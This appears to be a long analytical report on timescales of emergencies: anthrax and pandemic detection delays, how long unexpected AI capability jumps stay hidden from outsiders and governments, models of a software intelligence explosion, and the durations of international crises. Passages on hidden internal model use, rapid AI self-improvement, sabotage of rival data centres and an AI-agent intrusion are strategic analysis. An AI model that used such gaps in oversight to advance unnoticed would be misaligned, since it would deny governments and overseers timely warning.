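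By then at least seven other people were already ill. The first had developed symptoms on 22 September, according to the list of patients in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*. Laboratory tests did not identify anthrax in any of the seven until at least 12 October. Most of them had the skin form of the disease, which doctors can mistake for an insect bite. In the end there were 22 cases, and five people died.

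*Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* gives a median of four days from exposure to symptoms for six patients who inhaled anthrax on a known date. Patients then waited a median of three more days before seeing a doctor. Emergency departments misdiagnosed two of the 11 inhalation patients with a stomach infection or an ordinary virus and sent them home the day before they were admitted to hospital. The outbreak was also too small and scattered for health agencies to detect by watching for unusual numbers of people with similar symptoms.

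After the first diagnosis, the attacker posted more letters, postmarked 9 October. A Washington mail centre processed one of them on 12 October, and staff in a senator's office opened it on 15 October, according to *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*. Health agencies responded at once, but a worker who inhaled anthrax at the mail centre on 12 October could expect symptoms around 16 October, which left perhaps a day to give that person antibiotics before the illness began. Late on 19 October a hospital admitted one of the centre's employees with suspected anthrax, and two of the centre's workers died.

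*Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* reports that people fell ill five to nine days after exposure in the cases where investigators could estimate the exposure date. Some people who inhaled anthrax after an accident at a Soviet military facility in 1979 did not fall ill until weeks later. A longer incubation period gives doctors more time to treat people who know they were exposed, but it delays the first warning if nobody knows about the attack.

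The medical emergency lasted about two months, but finding the culprit took years. Some American officials and commentators at first suspected Iraq. In August 2008, almost seven years after the letters, the FBI publicly named an American government scientist as the attacker.

### How a contagious disease grows

The speed of an epidemic depends on two numbers. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The generation time is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If R is above 1, the epidemic grows, and its doubling time is roughly

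doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(R).

With an R of 2.5 and a generation time of four days, infections double about every three days. Going from 100 infections to a million takes 13.3 doublings, or about 40 days if nothing slows the epidemic. In practice, growth slows as people take precautions or become immune.

The incubation period affects the speed less directly. If people become infectious only after they feel ill, doctors can isolate many of them before they infect others. If the generation time is shorter than the incubation period, much of the transmission happens before symptoms appear, and isolating sick people comes too late to prevent it.

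AI help with planning does not change any of these times. An attacker who used AI to prepare in six months instead of a year would release a disease with the same incubation period, and infected people would pass it on at the same rate. The epidemic would start sooner, but the authorities would have just as long to respond once it began.

A more transmissible disease would leave less time to respond. The table shows the time from detection to a million infections, assuming a generation time of four days. The column for an R of 1.25 shows the effect of measures that halve transmission.

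| Infections at detection | R = 1.25 | R = 2.5 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 165 days | 40 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 124 days | 30 days | 17 days |
| 10,000 | 83 days | 20 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 41 days | 10 days | 6 days |

With an R of 2.5, infections grow tenfold every ten days, so detecting the epidemic at ten times as many infections leaves ten fewer days to respond. Suppose a government needs two weeks to agree on restrictions and put them into force, and wants to do so before a million people are infected. It has to detect the epidemic before there are about 40,000 infections if R is 2.5, or about 3,600, less than a tenth as many, if R is 5.

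Official case counts make an epidemic look like it is at an earlier stage than it is. If ten days pass between infection and a confirmed test, an epidemic that doubles every three days grows tenfold in that time. When laboratories have confirmed 100 cases, about 1,000 people are already infected, even if every one of them later gets a test. The government then has 30 days left, instead of the 40 it would have if only 100 people were infected.

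### COVID-19 and mpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency almost eight weeks after the earliest known patient fell ill. A joint study by the WHO and China dated that patient's first symptoms to 8 December 2019, though genetic studies suggest that the virus was infecting people in November, and possibly October. The WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December, 23 days after the first known symptoms. It declared the emergency 30 days later, on 30 January 2020.

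How much the virus spread in those 53 days depends heavily on the doubling time. Infections grew about 190-fold if they doubled every week, but about 200,000-fold if they doubled every three days. This is one reason officials struggled early in 2020 to judge how late they were.

A WHO committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend a declaration, so the decision came a week later than it might have. During that week, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, doubling roughly every two days. The virus probably wasn't spreading quite that fast, because laboratories were also confirming earlier infections. The WHO's 24-hour notification rule would not have shortened the delay, since it applies to a government's report and not to the committee's deliberations.

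Identification can take even longer if a new strain resembles one that doctors already know. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes an outbreak of a new strain of mpox that began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain four months later, in January 2024, and published the first validated laboratory test for it in August, the same month the WHO declared an international emergency. The strain spread slowly. If a disease's cases doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, they would double about 40 times in four months, which is more than enough to infect everyone on Earth.

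### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), co-written by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist Kevin Esvelt, distinguishes two kinds of pandemic that could threaten civilization, "Wildfire" and "Stealth".

A wildfire pandemic is fast and obviously lethal. Hospitals would soon notice it, so the problem would be responding in time. Gopal and colleagues worry that the people who supply food, water, power and policing would die or refuse to work, and that others would then have to leave home to find supplies, spreading the disease further. Fear alone could have this effect, even where cases were falling.

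Gopal and colleagues use the Omicron variant of COVID-19 as their measure of speed. It infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its identification. Omicron probably spread faster than a visibly deadly disease would. By the time it arrived, many people had relaxed their precautions, and most infections were mild enough for people to go on seeing others. If a disease killed a large share of those infected, people would stay at home much sooner, as long as supplies held out. But the scenario Gopal and colleagues describe begins when supplies fail, so staying at home would offer little protection.

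A stealth pandemic causes few symptoms at first and serious illness or death years later. HIV, the closest natural example, spread among people for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981, though it spreads much more slowly than a respiratory virus. If a faster-spreading disease behaved this way, most people could be infected before anyone knew it was dangerous. Like a leak of model weights, the emergency would become irreversible, or nearly so, long before the harm appeared. Only a treatment could then help people already infected, and doctors would not have years to develop one unless somebody had discovered the infection early.

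Both scenarios are worst cases, and neither has happened with a respiratory disease. Their different timescales call for different preparations. Governments need protective equipment ready before a wildfire pandemic starts, while a stealth pandemic requires a way to find the disease in people who don't feel ill.

### What earlier detection would gain

Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for, while ordinary tests detect one known disease at a time. Sewage also contains material from infected people who never see a doctor.

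The method has already given some early warnings. The American sequencing project Lungfish (2026) reports that in 2025 it found measles in wastewater from two states before health authorities there had received any case reports. Measles causes a distinctive rash, so doctors had a fair chance of recognizing it.

How many days such a system gains depends on how few people must be infected before it detects a disease and how quickly it returns results. If doctors would notice a new disease at 10,000 infections and sequencing finds it at 1,000, sequencing gains ten days at a doubling time of three days, but that gain is lost if the laboratory takes ten days to process and confirm the sample. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to $100 million a year on an American network that would share its results within days.

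The time gained would probably be small for a wildfire pandemic, because a few patients with an unusual and severe illness might alert doctors just as early. For the mpox strain, it might have been up to four months. For a stealth pandemic, it could be years, since doctors would otherwise notice nothing until people became seriously ill.

How soon an outbreak is detected also depends on where samples are collected. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) considers sampling at airports and in intensive care units. Airport sewage can reveal a virus in travellers who feel well, whereas genetic tests in intensive care find only diseases that have already made someone very ill. An outbreak that begins far from any sampling site can double many times before it reaches one.

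Governments might not act on an early signal. Gopal and colleagues ask whether they would impose costly restrictions when nobody had been hospitalised or died and only scientists were alarmed. After an alert about a stealth pandemic, scientists would first have to show that the virus was dangerous, which could take months without any patients to study. A government that waited for proof could lose most of the time that sequencing had gained.

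### Medicines and protective equipment

AI can help design a vaccine, but design was already quick in 2020. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January, so an instant AI design would have saved at most about two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, some 11 months later. Most of that time went into testing the vaccine in people and preparing to manufacture it.

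According to Gopal and colleagues, it took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The US government aims to make a vaccine widely available nationwide within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. Omicron infected half of Europe in its first 100 days, so even a vaccine that met this goal would have come 30 days too late for those people.

Faster trials and factories would help, but restrictions and protective equipment can take effect much sooner. In the example with an R of 2.5, a government that halved transmission when there were 10,000 infections would have 83 days instead of 20 before there were a million. If it reduced R below 1, the epidemic would shrink. Gopal and colleagues therefore want countries to stockpile better protective equipment for essential workers, who could start using it on the day of the warning.

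## How long unexpected AI capability jumps take to come to light

A new ability in an AI model has no obvious symptoms, unlike a disease, which even a slow health service eventually notices because people fall ill. A company can use the model internally for weeks without anyone outside knowing, and its own staff may not know everything the model can do.

A capability jump does no harm by itself, but it could start an emergency if somebody misused the new ability before defenders knew about it, or if a rival government feared falling permanently behind. In recent cases, outsiders took between a month and about a year to learn of a jump.

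### From training to recognition

Pretraining, the longest phase of training, teaches a model to predict text. It occupies large data centres for several months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Reinforcement learning follows. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers test unfinished versions during training, so they may know of a new ability before training ends.

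When a test gives a surprising result, staff have to rule out luck and leaked answers, then find out how far the ability extends. This can take days or months. The news may also not get beyond one team, as happened with the early signs of the July 2026 attack.

Companies have commercial reasons to delay disclosure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish data on its training progress because the data would show competitors where it stood. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in order to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

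Governments have often depended on what companies choose to tell them. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the American and British testing institutes examined models only before public release and could not track models in internal use. They wanted developers to quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A company could start using a model internally and announce it publicly between two summaries.

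Foreign governments usually learn last, unless they have spies in the company or have stolen the weights.

### Why an ability can lie unnoticed

Developers don't program a model's abilities one by one, so nobody has a list of them. People find out what a model can do by trying things, and an attempt can fail because of a poor prompt, missing tools or too little computing power.

The classic case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI made GPT-3 available in June 2020, and a few users soon noticed that it did better when it worked step by step. Researchers at Google published the first systematic study in January 2022, 19 months after GPT-3 became available. In May 2022 another team added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, which raised the share solved by the same model, a later version of GPT-3,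 from 18% to 79%.

Tests can also hide progress by restricting what a model may use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which use more computing power on each answer. One index, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on working under such limits. A government that relied on this test alone would have missed the change.

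Sometimes it takes more training to bring out the ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rival who knew only GPT-4o's pretraining loss could not have known that a model like o3 was within reach.

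Rare successes are easy to miss too. If a model can break into a certain kind of system once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. A popular model may receive that many requests within minutes of its release, so the public can quickly discover abilities that the company overlooked for months.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

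The dates in the table mark different kinds of event, so the delays are only roughly comparable.

| What changed | When it began | When outsiders learned of it or reacted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes the low cost of training its V3 model | 26 December 2024 | 27 January 2025 | 32 days |
| Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
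| Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold | by 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss begins to fall faster | February 2026 | 22 November 2026 | about 9 months |
| Anthropic's models begin to improve faster | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | about a year |

The Chinese company DeepSeek publicly previewed its reasoning model in November and reported in a December paper that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Investors paid little attention until a week after the full version of the reasoning model, R1, came out on 20 January. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss of any company. In their panic, investors overestimated the jump, since the $5.6 million left out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

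Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, internally for 30 days before the public learned it existed. Fortune revealed it on 26 March because Anthropic had left a draft announcement where outsiders could read it. Anthropic said when it announced the model in April that it had been discussing it with American officials, so the government knew before the public did. Part of the delay was useful, because Anthropic was preparing to give selected organizations access so that they could repair flaws first. If a less careful company had built the model and let someone attack with it in the six weeks between first internal use and the announcement, the software's owners would have had no warning.

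Experts with access to confidential data can also take months to reach a view. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

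### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements showing that its models had improved much faster at predicting text since the beginning of the year. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is

loss = −average of ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A better model gives the right text a higher probability, so its loss is lower. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used the formula in this form, the typical probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model.

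OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In the nine months before OpenAI published the data, the loss fell by about as much as it would have in five years at the old pace. The lines use the models' release dates, so OpenAI's staff must have seen the improvement earlier.

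Outsiders could use the released models all this time but could not see how quickly the underlying measure was changing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the publication as rare transparency from a company that keeps its models closed. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve.

Researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, AI need not have sped up the research much, and progress may slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years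 apart.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Broader capability scores don't show the same break. METR hypothesised on 5 December that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

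OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five to six months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to the loss and go past each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A government that tracked only loss could therefore still be surprised.

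### How fast AI could improve itself

The largest jump that people worry about would come from AI systems doing AI research. Each improvement would help the systems find the next one faster. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, ask whether better software alone could keep this going with a fixed number of chips. They call the result a software intelligence explosion.

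Their model depends on a parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. Improvements get harder to find, but each doubling of the software also doubles the research that the AI systems can do. The time needed for successive doublings changes by a constant factor:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slows if r is below 1, because each takes longer. The table uses Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

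| r | Each doubling takes | Time to 32 times the capability | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 2.5 years | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 29% less time | 12 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 3 | 37% less time | 10 weeks | 11 weeks |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r with fixed hardware is about 0.5 to 2. A thousandfold improvement would take 84 years at the low end of that range and 14 weeks at the high end, so the model is much more useful for showing what the timing depends on than for predicting it.

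They based r on past progress in fields such as image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their estimate to 1 to 4 to allow for other kinds of improvement, then lowered it because past researchers had more computing power every year. Experiments need chips, and millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might mostly wait for results. But these researchers could also design better experiments and learn more from small ones.

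Training also takes time. If the first training run after automation takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they would all fit into 20 months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the whole process between one and three times as long.

A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Its authors call the model extremely basic and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

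There is some evidence of how much AI already speeds up this research. METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

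Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that computing power grew no faster than before, so software had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour had to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the increase at about ten times. If this effect compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

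That extrapolation holds only if the feedback keeps strengthening. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson accepts that AI provides much more research labour than expected, but still thinks a shortage of computing power could later cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way". Another worry is that some improvements work only in ever larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips can't support. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson judges this effect to be small.

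Others doubt that AI caused the acceleration at all. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. If so, the acceleration happens once at each company and doesn't cause further acceleration. METR's evidence against this explanation may be among the material that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

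METR also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours in public models. At that rate, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in a little over nine months, and a working year in just under two years.

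*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, and that a later update put it at about 3.5 months for recent models. The latest figure is almost the same as that update. Progress is very fast, but the doubling time has not visibly kept shrinking, which it would if AI were already strongly accelerating its own development. The tasks have changed between updates, so a moderate acceleration might not show in the data.

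This evidence mostly supports months, not hours, with years a serious possibility if r is below 1 or full automation takes longer than expected. Even with r at 3, and assuming training and experiments take no time, the model's doubling time falls below three hours only about 80 days after full automation, when capability has already grown 4,000-fold. Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" would need a kind of improvement that requires neither training nor experiments.

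### When a rival finds out

A political crisis over a sudden lead would begin when a rival learned of the lead or wrongly believed there was one. Because the news can arrive months late, even a gradual improvement could cause a sudden crisis. The reaction to DeepSeek came all at once, although the cost figure was a month old. Donald Trump called it a wake-up call the same day. Members of Congress demanded new American limits on chip sales to China after R1, but these followed only in April, 11 weeks later.

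Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large enough lead in AI could provoke an attack. A state with far superior AI might find ways to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines, shoot down their missiles or destroy their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. The rivals might therefore act "before their window closes", by secretly spoiling training runs, attacking data centres through the internet or, in the extreme case, bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate through AI, much as nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

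If AI research accelerated itself, a country that was behind would have more reason to fear that its chance to act was running out. In Eth and Davidson's model with r set to 2, a country 60 days behind would reach full automation when its rival's AI was six times as capable as its own. A month later, the rival's AI would be 32 times as capable. If capability instead doubled every month, the gap would stay at fourfold.

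This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see the advance they are supposed to prevent. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for a month before the public knew, and the change in OpenAI's pretraining stayed private for nine months. Rivals would also have to agree on which advance is intolerable. Even with METR's findings, Davidson could not say whether an explosion was coming, so a foreign intelligence service with less information might easily attack over a false alarm or wait too long. Sabotage might also achieve little, because the developer would keep its knowledge and probably copies of its weights, and could resume once it had repaired the damage or found other chips.

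A lead in AI also takes time to become a military advantage. Finding submarines requires sensors in the ocean, and missile defence requires interceptors, both of which take time to build. A cyberweapon would be quicker, although it would still need a way into well-defended networks. Until the leader has such capabilities, a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate, so the rival has less need to attack soon and is more dangerous to attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, though some people argued that it should.

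These doubts make an immediate attack unlikely, but a government might still issue a threat within hours of learning about a rival's lead. The rival would then find it hard to prove that it had stopped training. Satellites can show that missiles have left a launch site, but not whether a data centre is still training a particular model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to other states and agreeing in advance on which actions would prompt which responses. Governments would then probably learn of a rival's lead earlier, while it was still small, and inspectors would not have to negotiate access during the crisis.

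## How long international crises have lasted

If one government threatened another over a sudden lead in AI, the two would be in an international crisis. Political scientists have recorded how long hundreds of past crises lasted, though we can't use those records to predict how fast an AI system would act.

The best-known collection of international crises comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which the political scientist Michael Brecher founded in 1975. *A Study of Crisis* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1997) covered 412 crises between 1918 and 1994. The project has kept adding cases, and its current version contains 512 crises from 1918 to 2021.

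### What counts as a crisis, and when it starts and ends

The project defines a state as in crisis when its highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) recounts that an influential earlier definition by Charles Hermann required surprise and a short time to respond. Brecher and Wilkenfeld required only that the time be finite, so a crisis in their data may give leaders months to respond.

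In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, the codebook for individual states, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) date the start of a state's crisis to the day its leaders perceived the threat. The whole crisis starts when the first state perceives a threat, and ends when the last state involved sees the threat, the time pressure and the risk of fighting fall back towards normal. The coders look for these dates in diaries, memoirs and speeches. If they can't find the exact day, they record only the month and year.

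This means that the length of a crisis is measured from detection, not onset. Soviet missiles began to arrive in Cuba in September 1962, but President Kennedy learned of them only on 16 October. The weeks in between don't count towards the length of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Half of crises last more than ten weeks

*Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* (Chiba and Johnson, 2019) analysed 255 crises from 1946 to 2001 in which at least two opposing states saw themselves as in crisis. The shortest lasted two days and the longest 1,462 days, or four years. The median was 70 days and the mean about 146.

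The mean is twice the median because long crises exceed the median by much more than short ones fall below it. A crisis five times as long as the median lasts 280 days longer, while one a fifth as long is only 56 days shorter. Two crises, which began in Yugoslavia in 1992 and the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998, lasted more than 1,000 days. Without them the mean would still be about 137 days. Most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the many crises that lasted half a year or more.

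Of the three curves that Chiba and Johnson tried, a log-normal curve fitted the durations best. On such a curve, the logarithms of the durations follow the familiar bell shape, and

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2),

where σ measures how widely the durations vary. A mean of 146 and a median of 70 give a σ of about 1.2, the same as Chiba and Johnson's own estimate. The curve then gives a rough idea of how many crises end by a certain time:

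| Time since the start | Share of crises that have ended |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 30 days | 24% |
| 70 days | 50% |
| 180 days | 78% |
| 1 year | 91% |

These values come from the curve, not from counts of actual crises, and they are least reliable at the extremes. The curve also shows that crises tend to become harder to end. The chance that an ongoing crisis ends on a given day peaks at about 1.1% in the fourth week, then falls to about 0.4% after a year.

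Longer crises aren't always safer. Chiba and Johnson cite earlier research which found that they are more likely to turn violent. Leaders also have to keep their forces ready throughout, which is expensive and creates more opportunities for accidents.

### Why coalitions make crises longer

In 54 of the 255 crises, at least one side included a military coalition, a group of states that threaten to use force together. These crises lasted 241 days on average, compared with 120 for the rest.

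Chiba and Johnson think this is because coalition members have to bargain among themselves before they can bargain with their opponent. When the Soviet Union demanded the demilitarization of West Berlin in 1958, the Western powers needed several rounds of talks to agree on an answer. Bargaining is also harder for the opponent, which has to work out what several governments want and which will prevail.

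But a long crisis could also be the cause of a coalition rather than its result, because allies have more time to join. In 31 of the 54 cases, the coalition joined a crisis that was already under way. Chiba and Johnson therefore split such crises into phases and counted only the days after the coalition joined as coalition time. They also compared crises within the same long-running conflict, such as one Arab-Israeli crisis with another.

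Some hidden feature of a crisis could still affect both its length and the chance of a coalition. Chiba and Johnson therefore estimated the two together, using the number of neighbouring states as an outside influence on whether a coalition forms. A state with many neighbours has more potential partners nearby, and they assume that the number of neighbours doesn't otherwise affect the length of a crisis. They found that coalitions tend to form in crises that would otherwise have been short, so the simpler comparison had understated the effect. Their final estimate is that a coalition adds about 284 days (95% confidence interval 163 to 488).

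The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. The model predicts that a crisis without a coalition would last only 12 days on average, at least outside a long-running conflict, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days that crises without a coalition actually lasted. The assumption about neighbours may also be wrong, because disputes in regions with many small states may be harder to settle for other reasons.

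Governments that wanted to respond jointly to an AI emergency would have to bargain in a similar way. They would need to agree on what had happened, what to do and who should bear the cost, perhaps while the harm was still growing.

### How quickly states respond

The time between a trigger and a state's main response is a better measure of how quickly leaders decide than the crisis's total length. The project records this time in days for each state, but its codebook gives no average or range. The project dates the response to when leaders formulated it, if known, so the figure is closer to the time to decide than the time to act.

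Kennedy settled on a naval quarantine of Cuba on 20 October 1962, four days after learning of the missiles, and it took effect four days later, on 24 October.

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes several quicker responses. On 4 October 2002 an American delegation accused North Korea of obtaining technology for nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it the next day. In August 2008 Georgia mobilized and declared war a day after Russian troops moved inside South Ossetia. On 24 November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian fighter during what it described as a 17-second violation of its airspace.

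Data in days can't separate the fastest of these cases from slower ones. The day of the trigger counts as day one, so a response after ten minutes and one after ten hours get the same value. *Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg, 2025) shows this problem in the conflict between Israel and Gaza, using records from 2007 to 2017 at five-minute intervals. The two sides tended to respond to attacks within a day, though their response times varied. Daily records can't show who was reacting to whom if one side attacks in the morning and the other retaliates that afternoon, because both events have the same date. For an exchange between automated systems, even five-minute intervals might be too long to show the order of events.

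### How opening moves shape escalation

Beardsley and colleagues studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They looked at whether the act that triggered each crisis was violent, whether the threatened state responded with violence, and what the triggering state did next. They argue that the early stages may be the most volatile because neither side yet knows the other's limits.

States were more likely to respond to a non-violent trigger without violence if the state that caused it had high military spending or many allies. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness, so it doesn't tempt the other side to attack. States with a good human rights record were also more likely to respond to such triggers without violence.

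Some of the most persistent violence occurred in crises where the states involved perceived only a low threat. In 36 such crises, violence occurred at all three stages. Beardsley and colleagues tentatively suggest that leaders feel freer to hit back when they don't expect a major war. Many of these cases were border clashes that both sides probably expected to stay local.

The data supported only five of the study's 18 hypotheses, so these patterns are suggestive at best. They are also difficult to apply to AI because Beardsley and colleagues treat the opening move as a signal of a government's strength and determination. An AI agent that broke into another country's network by accident would send no such signal, but the victim might think it had and respond within a day. Identifying the source can take longer, as in July 2026, when Hugging Face needed a week after the attack to find out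 whose agents were responsible.

*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) also examines the later moves. Its data record who did what to whom, and in what order, in 475 crises, coded partly by people and partly by a language model. The moves include raising an alert, withdrawing diplomats, bombing a target, holding a meeting and agreeing to a ceasefire. The paper estimates whether each kind of move tends to shorten or lengthen the rest of the crisis.

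Two old theories disagree about how tough moves affect the length of a crisis. The deterrence model predicts that they shorten it by making an opponent back down, while the spiral model predicts that they prolong it by provoking retaliation. When tested against data on international crises, neither theory held in its classic form. The effect seems to depend on the circumstances. Sending troops to a border, for example, may calm one crisis and worsen another.

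A shorter crisis isn't necessarily a better one. A crisis may end quickly because a country surrenders to an invader, and a measure based only on the remaining time can't distinguish that from a peaceful settlement.

### What ended very short crises

Some of the shortest confrontations ended because a much weaker state gave in. On 14 March 1939, Hitler told President Hácha of Czechoslovakia that German troops were in position along the borders of Bohemia and Moravia. Hácha surrendered within hours. On 9 July 1947, the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia withdraw from talks on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe. The Czechoslovak government withdrew the next day. Both cases fit Chiba and Johnson's finding that crises are shorter when one side is much stronger. They also suggest that a country with an overwhelming lead in AI might win a confrontation before diplomats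 could do much.

Other short crises ended with a single use of force. On 21 February 1973, a Libyan airliner lost its way and flew over the Sinai, which Israel occupied at the time. Israeli fighters shot it down within about 20 minutes, killing 108 people. The codebook lists this as a crisis in which Israel and Libya did not communicate. It is probably the closest case here to the feared AI emergency, because the airliner had strayed by accident and Israel decided to shoot before anyone established that.

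### Events the crisis data leave out

Iakhnis and James collected 86 "near crises" between 1918 and 2015. In these, a state perceived a threat and a limited time to respond, but no heightened chance of military hostilities, and the dispute never grew into a full crisis. Some ended almost at once, such as a dispute between the United States and China over the kidnapping of an American embassy employee, which lasted from 26 to 27 November 1959. Others went on for years, including the dispute between Britain and Libya that followed the killing of a police officer in London in 1984.

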